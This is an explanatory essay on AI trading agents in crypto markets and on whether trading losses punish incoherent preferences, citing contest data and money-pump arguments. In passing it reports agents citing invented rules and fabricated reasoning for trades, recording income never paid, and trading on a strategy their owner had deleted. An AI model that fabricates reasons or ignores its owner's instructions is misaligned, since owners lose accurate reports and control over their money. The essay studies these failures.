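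A better test would compare victims with people who sent similar public orders for the same tokens but were not attacked. Without that control group, 37.2% is an upper limit on the share of victims who switched within 60 days because of a first attack, and the true share could be far lower.

### Where an AI agent can change

The same question of who did the learning arises with AI agents, which can change in several places:

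| What changes | Who usually changes it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: the agent's notes on earlier decisions | The agent | At its next decision |
| Operating layer: prompts, settings, checks and order handling | Developer or owner | At the next decision, after any testing |
| Wallet or exchange: where orders go | Developer or owner | At the next order |
| Model weights: the numbers that training adjusts | Developer | After a training run |
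| Capital: which agents have money to trade | Owner | When the owner moves the money, or it runs out |

The operating layer is everything around the model, including memory, but memory has its own row because the agent can write to it without help.

Agents often can't make the other changes even when they have a reason to. In DX Terminal Pro, the contest in which 3,505 agents traded joke tokens, an agent could swap the approved tokens but couldn't withdraw money, edit its settings or trade anywhere else. An agent that concluded trading was a bad deal could only decline to trade.

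### What the developers fixed before launch

The best-documented adaptation took place before those agents had real money, when Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They tested revisions on groups of about 2,000 agents and on 3,000 recorded situations, and used another language model to label the agents' stated reasons.

In early tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, explained that past decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented rules.

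The order of the prompt mattered as much as its content. When the developers moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Fees were also the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade, but that share fell below 10% when the developers mentioned the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

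When the developers gave agents a minimum rate of inaction for each level of the owner's activity setting, the agents treated the minimum as a target. Agents at the highest level then traded in 8.3% of decisions, less often than agents at the middle level (10.7%). Replacing the numbers with comparisons restored the intended order.

The contest's practice of eliminating its weakest token and compensating the holders caused another problem. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, test agents placed 4,938 orders to sell it in three hours. The developers rewrote the prompt so that it explained the compensation before the crash, and the share of money that agents invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

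These figures all measure whether the agents behaved as the developers intended. Some of the fixes may have cost owners money, because fees were so high that reluctance to trade was arguably the better policy. The median vault in the live contest lost about half its stake, while a vault whose agent never traded would have kept all of it.

The fix for invented rules also seems to have been incomplete. In the live contest, Barton and colleagues found fabricated reasoning in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The test covered only decisions to sell, so its result isn't directly comparable with these figures. The developers had frozen the prompt and the model for those three weeks, so changes to them can't explain the fall. Owners may have written clearer instructions, or the agents that fabricated most may have stopped trading.

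### Automatic exits and written warnings

The biggest measured improvement on Hyperliquid came from a rule that closes a position automatically once it has lost 2% or gained 4%, rather than leaving that decision to the model. In a paired analysis, which compares outcomes for the same positions, Barton and colleagues found that the rule added 39 basis points per position, with a margin of error from 21 to 57. About 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that the exchange had liquidated, where the rule saved an average of 717 basis points.

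The rule reduced losses without making the agents profitable. Under the best of the 16 exit rules in the analysis, positions would still have lost an average of 9.5 basis points, though the margin of error includes a small profit. A software error also left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit during one 48-hour period.

Written warnings had less effect. One prompt required agents to calculate how far they were from liquidation before opening a position. They stated the distance in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% versus 1.2%), probably because agents tended to do the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

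Agents' leverage depended mainly on their owners' risk settings and on any figure in their owners' written strategies. Recent profits and losses had no comparable effect, so agents didn't become noticeably more careful after losing money.

Some written rules do work. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, telling a GPT-based agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets lowered the share of its money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The effect appeared in all six pairs of test runs, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. This rule specified how much cash to hold, whereas the liquidation prompt asked for a calculation and left the amount to the model.

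### Does memory help?

An agent's memory can change every few minutes, but faster change hasn't reliably meant better trading. Hyperliquid agents that wrote to memory more often tended to have worse results, with a correlation of −0.20. This doesn't prove that writing to memory caused the worse results, because an agent that is losing money may have more to write about.

Individual cases leave less room for other explanations. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Agents also recorded income from funding payments that the simulation never made. They often tried to condense their notes, but 40% of those attempts made the notes longer.

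*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong lesson can persist in an agent's memory. The agent applies the lesson to its next task, then draws the same lesson from the result. Deleting the original note isn't enough if the agent has already written a new one. The paper's alternative keeps the raw record of what happened and writes fresh guidance for each task. It succeeded more often than the other memory designs tested, but the tests used general tasks, not trading.

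Other researchers think trading agents need more memory. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) proposes an agent that looks up its own past trades from similar market conditions. The month-long test in *LiveMACE* offers some support, since adding memory reduced the worst losses for all five models. But it raised returns for only two, by 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points, and lowered Qwen3-Max's return by 6.5 points. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson.

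### Changing or retraining the model

Replacing an agent's model is easy, but it may not improve the trades. Barton and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models by replaying 416 recorded situations and measuring how far each decision fell short of the best achievable result. The models' average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

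When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90% to 95%. These changes had no measurable effect on the results, because all the models' choices were about as good as random ones. The test cost $8.25 to run with one of the Qwen models and $203.61 with Claude.

Barton and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model on trading records instead of looking for a better one. Their laboratory trained a model on 41,203 recorded decisions, and its score on the laboratory's own test fell from 119 to 96, where lower is better. This is an early internal result that nobody outside the laboratory has checked, and the laboratory doesn't claim that the model trades profitably.

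The evidence that training can improve forecasts is firmer. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions whose answers were already known. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, and rewarded accurate probabilities. The gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often events happened fell by 31%.

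The trained model also had a slightly lower (better) Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, than Claude Opus 4.5 and three other commercial models. It scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Opus. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.189. When the models could see those prices, none reliably beat them. The training therefore made the model better calibrated but didn't give it an advantage a trader could use.

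Learning from new events would also be slow, because the questions in that study closed between 7 and 90 days after the forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment that trains agents on live questions, where agents can't be rewarded until the outcome is known.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Several systems leave the weights alone and let a language model revise the trading agent's prompt. In *EvolveTrade*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in 15 large US stocks. Every five trading days, a second copy of the model read the agent's reasoning and results and rewrote its instructions. The table compares it with an agent that had the same tools and a fixed prompt, using GPT-5-mini for the first three months and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest:

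| Month | Market | Return with a fixed prompt | Return with a rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sideways | +3.3% | +5.1% |
| April 2025 | Sharp fall, then recovery | −4.7% | −6.6% |
| September 2025 | Rising | +4.9% | +6.8% |
| November 2025 | Falling | −2.2% | −1.1% |
| February 2026 | Sideways | +2.3% | +2.9% |
| April 2026 | Rising | +4.7% | +3.7% |

Rewriting helped in four of six months. It did worst in April 2025, when prices moved most sharply and adaptation should have been most useful.

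Rewriting the agent's prompt every day produced worse results than rewriting it every five days or leaving it fixed. Over the three months of 2025 tested with GPT-5-mini, the agent earned an average of 0.16% with daily rewrites, 1.78% with rewrites every five days, and 1.15% with a fixed prompt.

Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues found a similar contrast between methods in *ATLAS* (2025). In a two-month simulation of a falling market, a system that scored and revised the prompt every five days improved the average return of all seven models tested, and four made a profit. Weekly written reflections, which the agent had to interpret, helped four models and hurt three. In sideways and rising markets, revising the prompt helped some models and hurt others.

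The largest reported gain comes from a system that limits what the model may change. In *SHARP*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a stock-trading agent a list of explicit rules. A language model studied the 20 worst days in four months of trading, looked for recurring faults, and proposed changes to individual rules. The system kept a new list only if it did well enough in a separate month. The agent then traded on unseen data from the next two months with the rules frozen. Across three such periods and three industries, GPT-4o-mini's average return rose from 0.6% to 20.9%.

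Restricting the model to editing single rules seems to matter a great deal. In technology stocks, the agent earned 33.2% with these restricted edits and 7.3% with no edits, but lost 12.1% when the model could rewrite the whole prompt. Three periods are too few to establish a lasting advantage, and the simulation left out slippage and the effect of the agent's own trades on prices.

### Why one agent learns slowly from its losses

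A trading loss carries little information about the strategy behind it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Barton and colleagues compared identical set-ups on Hyperliquid, running on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one set-up lost $88 while the other made $21, so an agent that rewrites its strategy after such a loss is mostly responding to luck.

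Operators can learn faster than a single agent because they can pool results. The estimated gain of 39 basis points from the automatic exit was based on 6,400 positions from a fleet of roughly 500 to 600 agents, or about a dozen positions each. By a rough calculation, an agent with only its own dozen positions would have a margin of error of at least 160 basis points either way, four times the gain. It would need hundreds of positions to detect that the rule helped.

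Some mistakes are visible without any of this data. For example, a single trade is enough to reveal a forgotten fee. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists stale data and ignored costs among the errors an agent could catch by reviewing its own reasoning.

### Does money move to better agents?

A market can improve without any agent learning if bad agents lose their money and good ones receive more. This works only if past results predict future ones, and among the Hyperliquid agents they didn't. The correlation between agents' rankings in one period and the next was 0.018, indistinguishable from zero. An owner who moved money to the recent winners would have gained nothing, at least over these few weeks.

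Removing a dangerous configuration looks more promising than removing individual losers. Agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but had 62% of liquidations. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents at lower frequencies ended in liquidation. Owners chose these settings and may have differed in other ways, so frequency may not be the whole cause.

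### Whose adaptation is it?

Memory changes fastest, but the fastest change that clearly improved agents' behaviour came from developers, who revised the operating layer about once a day. Changing a wallet's route or exchange could be just as quick, but none of these studies measured an AI agent doing so after a loss.

Operators therefore deserve most of the credit. The systems built by Kim and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are partial exceptions, because a language model diagnosed the losses and wrote the changes. But people still set the rules that determined whether the result was a gain or a loss: how often the model could revise its instructions, how much it could change and, in Chen and colleagues' system, what test a revision had to pass.

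Owners' instructions may also matter. In DX Terminal Pro, owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to pick winners. Barton and colleagues didn't assign the instructions at random, so careful owners may also have chosen better settings or traded less.

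## Do these losses punish incoherent preferences or only narrow incompetence?

The automatic exit rule made the Hyperliquid agents lose less without changing anything they preferred. If that is typical, permissionless markets could take a great deal of money from AI agents without making them any more coherent. The claim that these markets punish incoherence has four premises:

1. An incoherent agent accepts trades that together leave it certainly worse off.
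2. Somebody finds those trades and offers them.
3. The losses are large enough to matter beside the agent's other costs.
4. The agent or its owner responds by removing the contradiction, and doesn't just fix one mistake or leave the market.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates the first premise with a customer who pays a penny to change pizza toppings, then makes two free swaps and ends up with the original topping. This is a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

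Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, which pushes the agent towards rational behaviour. But he points out that competition only puts pressure on behaviour that competitors currently exploit. He expects a self-improving AI to also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, if doing so takes few resources.

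### Can foresight save an agent with circular preferences?

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a money pump shows irrationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational.

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid the usual money pump if it knows which offers are coming and thinks ahead. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. It expects to be offered three trades: A for C, then C for B, then B plus $1 for A. It sees that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus $1. It prefers C to that, so it makes only the first trade and pays nothing.

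Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help:

1. Pay $1 and keep A, which ends the offers.
2. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, which also ends the offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent would accept C at the last step, so refusing B means getting C, and it prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and it prefers A minus $1 to B. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep a token it already had.

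Pools on a DEX quote prices to everyone all the time, and nobody there makes offers like these, so a trader has no last offer to reason back from. But many language models choose each trade without planning the next, so they resemble Yudkowsky's pizza customer more than Gustafsson's careful planner.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the full tree of choices and make a plan before it starts. A person could remember the plan and follow it, but an AI agent can do so only if its software stores the plan and returns it intact. Lobstar Wilde lost its record of 52 million tokens in a crash, and one Hyperliquid agent kept following a strategy that its owner had deleted.

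### Agents that can't compare two options

Preferences can also violate the axioms without being circular. An agent may have no preference between ETH and an obscure token, and still have none after someone adds $1 to either option. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap, and it violates the completeness axiom. It differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would take whichever option had the extra dollar.

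Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent with such gaps in its preferences must pursue dominated strategies. The agent can avoid them by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. For example, if it swaps A for B, it will then refuse to swap B for A minus $1.

Gustafsson accepts that a simple pump is a poor way to exploit this agent, which might just keep B. But he builds another that the agent has to go along with, given certain assumptions. Suppose it has a gap between A and B that survives a $2 charge on A or a $1 charge on B:

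1. It can pay $1 and keep A, which ends the offers.
2. If it refuses, it can pay $2 and keep A.
3. If it refuses again, it can take B for free.
4. If it still refuses, it must choose between A for free and B minus $1.

At the last step, the agent might choose either option. If it refuses B at the third step, it could therefore end up with B minus $1 and could not get anything it prefers to B, so it would take B. At the second step, it might choose either A minus $2 or B. If it refuses to pay $1 at the start, it could therefore end up with A minus $2 and could not get anything it prefers to A minus $1, so it should pay. It ends up paying $1 for A, which it could have kept for free.

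One assumption here is that an agent avoids a possible loss when no possible gain could offset it. Another is that only the options still available should affect a choice. Thornley's rule conflicts with the second assumption because it makes past options matter. Gustafsson defends the assumption by arguing that an option the agent can no longer choose is a sunk cost.

Blockchains suit Thornley's rule quite well, because the ledger records every token a wallet has given up. A wallet could block any trade that would leave the agent with a worse version of something it used to own. The session loss budget that Ghosh tested is similar, because earlier losses count towards whether the next trade is allowed. An operator could therefore protect an agent without making its incomplete preferences complete, and the fourth premise would fail.

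### Can an observer recognise incoherence?

Suppose a trading agent swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, paying a fee each time. Its preferences may be circular, or it may have wanted that exact sequence of trades. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence arguments can't predict what an agent will do.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, as well as its behaviour. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped by the airline, since the traveller wanted the trip. But an agent that values money and gives it away for nothing has a reason to change, even if an outsider could invent a preference that would justify the trades.

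Grace describes three ways this pressure could work: agents could reform themselves, their makers could design or select more coherent ones, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It evidently hasn't made humans coherent, since many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries.

Developers have made the clearest improvements to trading agents, and they respond to problems they can see, such as a liquidated position or a forgotten fee. They may never notice a preference cycle that loses little money. Searching for one also takes computing power. The 12 tokens in DX Terminal Pro form 220 groups of three, and 99 contracts, about the number available to the Hyperliquid agents, form 156,849. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and *Math for AI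 safety* (2026) calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical theory.

### Which losses depend on incoherence?

To separate incoherence from other faults, it helps to ask whether a coherent agent with the same information and settings would lose as much, and whether an incoherent agent with good routing and firm limits would avoid the losses.

| Loss | Would a coherent agent lose as much? | Would good routing and limits save an incoherent agent? |
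|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack | Yes | Mostly |
| Outdated pool price | Yes | No, but it could stay out of the pool |
| Mispriced set of outcomes | Not alone, but a group of coherent agents could | No, if it sells the whole set |
| Leverage that ignores volatility | Yes, with the same beliefs or settings | Yes, with an enforced limit on leverage |
| Manipulated instructions | Yes | Mostly, with spending limits and approved recipients |
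| Circular swaps | No | No, but each round would cost less |

Losing money to a sandwich attack doesn't usually show that a trader's preferences are incoherent. A trader who signs a $20,000 order with a 1% slippage tolerance may lose $200, yet might refuse to pay $200 for guaranteed execution. Those choices would be inconsistent only if the trader knew the setting and knew that a bot would take the full tolerance. Usually the trader doesn't know about the bot or never chose the setting. The searcher also sees the trader's order without revealing its own, so the attack fails Gustafsson's condition.

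Liquidity providers' losses don't depend on incoherent preferences either. An arbitrageur knows the latest price on Binance, while the pool keeps offering the old one. A provider with perfectly consistent preferences would lose the same amount, and might accept the loss in return for fees.

Leverage is a less obvious case. A standard textbook rule for a trader who maximises expected utility is

leverage = μ ÷ (g × σ²)

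where μ is the expected return, σ is the volatility and g measures the trader's dislike of risk. In the most volatile sixth of the Hyperliquid positions, volatility was 5.7 times as high as in the calmest. At the same expected return, leverage should have been about 32 times lower, but the median was 5.0 in both groups. An agent could do this coherently only if it expected returns to be 32 times higher in the volatile group.

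That belief would be consistent but badly wrong. Barton and colleagues found that, even excluding liquidated positions, median returns fell from −8.5 basis points in the calmest sixth to −53.6 in the most volatile. A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their owners' risk settings. Each step up the five-point risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage, while volatility had no measurable effect on it.

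Manipulated instructions don't require incoherence either, because a coherent agent that trusts a false memory will still send money to the wrong address.

A mispriced set of outcomes has the form of a Dutch book, but the sellers may be different people, each with consistent beliefs. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype that would let traders convert YES tokens into NO tokens, as well as the reverse, and so correct more of these prices immediately. The punishment for an inconsistent price therefore depends partly on which conversions a program allows.

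Even if all of the $1.12 million that Gebele and colleagues estimated had come from individual traders with incoherent probabilities, it would equal only 0.3% of what Solana's sandwich bots made after fees. The two figures cover different periods, and the $1.12 million estimate misses traders who assembled their sets slowly, but neither point is likely to explain a gap this large.

Circular swaps are the only loss in the table that a coherent agent would be sure to avoid. None of the studies of AI trading agents identifies an agent that made such swaps because its preferences were circular.

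### Choices that change at random

Barton and colleagues' replay is the most direct evidence on consistency. Each model had to choose an asset and a direction three times in each of 280 situations, and could not choose to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed its trade in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, was 0.6.

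The Qwen models behaved roughly as if they picked at random among several equally good trades. If a model chooses among n equally likely trades, the chance that three choices all match is 1 ÷ n², so a match in 5% to 10% of situations corresponds to between three and five trades.

These changes caused no measurable loss, because the models' choices were no better than random ones. Their average scores stayed between 0.486 and 0.508, on a scale where picking at random scores 0.5. The owners' strategies were also loosely worded, so several trades could satisfy the same instructions.

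An agent trading live could still lose money by reversing its positions. The replay compared separate answers to the same question, so no model had to close one position before opening another. At 5.5 basis points a trade, each reversal on Hyperliquid would cost 11 basis points. An agent that reversed its position ten times a day would spend 1.1% of the position's value daily, even if its choices were no worse than other agents'.

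An agent with circular preferences reliably pays to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. An agent that chooses at random may refuse any of these swaps or reverse them, so an adversary can't count on it to complete the cycle.

The two are easy to confuse if a researcher asks each question only once. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but follows that ranking only with probability q in each comparison. The chance that its three answers form a circle is

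q × (1 − q)

An agent that follows its ranking 90% of the time will produce a circle in 9% of tests, compared with 25% for one that chooses at random.

Removing the option to do nothing may also have created some of the variation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational agent can look only partly rational if a researcher forces it to choose between options it can't compare. The replay can't show whether the models were indifferent, unable to compare the trades, or just noisy.

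### Other signs of inconsistency

Another result from Barton and colleagues looks more like a real contradiction. The Hyperliquid agents saw a list of nine assets: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents chose the third-largest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-largest, which wasn't on the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. A trader with a stable ranking of assets wouldn't change it because of where a list ended.

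However, a coherent trader might also choose from the list if searching further took time. Barton and colleagues also estimated that the effect cost only between nothing and $17,000, depending on the assumptions, while the agents lost $217,000 over roughly the same period.

Contradictions can also come from the owner. In DX Terminal Pro, some owners set trading activity to the lowest level but insisted in their written instructions that the agent trade. Their agents traded more than others at that level (3.95% of decisions, compared with 1.51%), but the setting still held them back. On Hyperliquid, written instructions often overrode the activity setting. Omohundro suggests that a system made of several parts often becomes irrational because each part pursues something reasonable. In these cases, it may be better to tell owners whether the setting or the written instructions take precedence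 than to change the model's preferences.

### How much do shoppers' contradictions cost?

Economists have measured the cost of inconsistent choices among shoppers. Suppose someone buys these baskets:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a loaf | $1 | $2 |
| Basket bought | 5 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 5 loaves |
| Cost of that basket | $14 | $14 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $13 | $13 |

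In the first week, the shopper pays $14 for basket A when basket B costs $13. In the second, they pay $14 for B when A costs $13. The first choice suggests that they prefer A, and the second suggests that they prefer B. A trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs $13 and sell it to the shopper for $14 in the other week, making $2 on sales of $28. The money-pump index is therefore 2 ÷ 28, or 7.1%.

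In general, for purchases that form a cycle,

index = sum of p_k · (x_k − x_{k+1}) ÷ sum of p_k · x_k

where x_k is the basket bought on occasion k, p_k is the list of prices at the time, and the basket after the last one is the first. The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to households' food purchases. They found many violations, but most had a small index, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. An earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), describes most households as not fully rational but close to it. Counting violations can therefore make people look much easier to exploit than they are.

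*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) also measures how far a consumer departs from maximising utility by how much money someone could extract from them. It describes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two definitions of utility maximisation, so whether a loss punishes incoherent preferences depends partly on what a researcher counts as rational.

The index would be misleading for a trading wallet because a trader buys ETH for what it will be worth later, whereas someone who buys apples usually wants to eat them. If bad news makes the trader sell the next day, the index may count a sensible change of mind as a contradiction.

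The mean or median index is also impractical to calculate for large datasets, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper. A vault in DX Terminal Pro made 86 transactions on average, which could form 204,680 cycles of three, not counting longer ones.

### Competition can protect an incoherent trader

An incoherent agent may lose less to each adversary as the number of adversaries grows. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) model a competitive economy in which consumers can have unusual preferences and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. They find that competition protects consumers whom a monopolist could have exploited.

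Suppose an agent trading on a DEX has circular preferences among three tokens and will pay up to 1% for each swap to one it prefers. If a single adversary controls all its trades, it can charge the full 1%, and the agent loses half its wealth in 23 rounds of three swaps. If anyone can use a pool with a 0.30% fee, no adversary can charge more than that. Losing half then takes 77 rounds, or 462 with a 0.05% fee, before gas and price impact.

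In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that these sequences of losing trades, called Dutch books, are almost always impossible in a competitive market without transaction costs. With transaction costs, they become plausible only when agents misjudge what they will do later. An agent that pays 0.30% for C without realising that it will soon swap C for B makes that mistake. The comparison is only an analogy, because their model covers preferences that change over time, not circular ones.

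Competition helps a trader only when rivals can offer a better price before the trader accepts one. It doesn't protect the victims of sandwich attacks, because they have already signed an order that accepts the worse price. The openness of a permissionless market therefore exposes traders to people who exploit signed orders, but may protect them from people who would exploit circular preferences.

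Experience can also change behaviour without bankrupting anyone. In a 2003 study, John List found that experienced sports-card traders were much less prone to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. This supports the idea that people can learn to behave more consistently by trading in markets. But an agent that is reluctant to give up what it owns is also hard to money-pump, because a money pump works only if the agent keeps trading. Removing this reluctance would not fix circular preferences and could cause an agent that has them to lose more money.

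### A study that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would give matched agents the same model, money, private route, fees and slippage tolerance, and vary only their preferences. Researchers could create circular preferences with an instruction that sounds reasonable. Suppose an agent can hold one of three tokens, which rank as follows:

| Token | Yield | Safety | Ease of withdrawal |
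|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A trading agent told to prefer whichever token is better on at least two of three measures can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To test whether these circular preferences cause losses, researchers could compare a group of such agents with a second group told to rank the tokens by yield alone, which gives a consistent order. A third group could pick tokens at random but swap as often as the first, to separate the effect of circular preferences from the cost of frequent trading.

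Before any trading, the researchers would have to check that the instructions worked. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes how to elicit a language model's preferences and calls them coherent if they are complete and transitive. The researchers should ask about each pair of tokens many times, list the tokens in both orders, and allow the answer "no preference". If they asked about each pair 20 times and required at least 15 answers to favor the same token, a model choosing at random would appear to have circular preferences only about once in 56,000 tests.

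They should then add a small charge to each swap. An indifferent agent would stop swapping, while one with circular preferences would keep paying until the charge exceeded the swap's worth to it. An agent that couldn't compare the tokens might still accept some swaps, so its answers could resemble random noise at low charges. Larger charges would help distinguish an inability to compare from noise.

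The agents would then trade in three kinds of market:

- **Pools only.** Nobody looks for circular preferences, but every swap costs 0.30%.
- **One adversary.** It can see each agent's past choices and make it private offers, with no pool to undercut it.
- **Several adversaries.** They have the same information and compete to make the best offer.

An agent with circular preferences would have lost 8.6% of its money after 30 swaps in the pools, compared with 26% if it had traded with a lone adversary that charged 1% a swap. If the market punishes incoherence itself, the circular group should lose more than the random group when there is one adversary, and the difference should shrink when several compete. If only frequent trading matters, the two groups should lose about the same. If bad routing or loose limits cause most losses in ordinary markets, giving every group good routing and tight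 limits should remove those losses, whatever the agents prefer.

The researchers should value each token at a fixed price, so that market movements don't hide the result. Barton and colleagues found that agents with identical prompts could differ by about $3,500 through chance alone, which is far more than a few circular trades would cost. The researchers should also count only what the agents paid to other traders and pools, not their computing costs.

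A final stage would test whether the agents learn coherence. The researchers could let each agent see its losses and revise its own instructions, then give it three new tokens, D, E and F, with the same pattern of rankings. An agent that had only learned to stop swapping A, B and C would trade the new tokens in a circle too. Owners could not be allowed to intervene during this stage, because they might fix the instructions themselves or withdraw the money.
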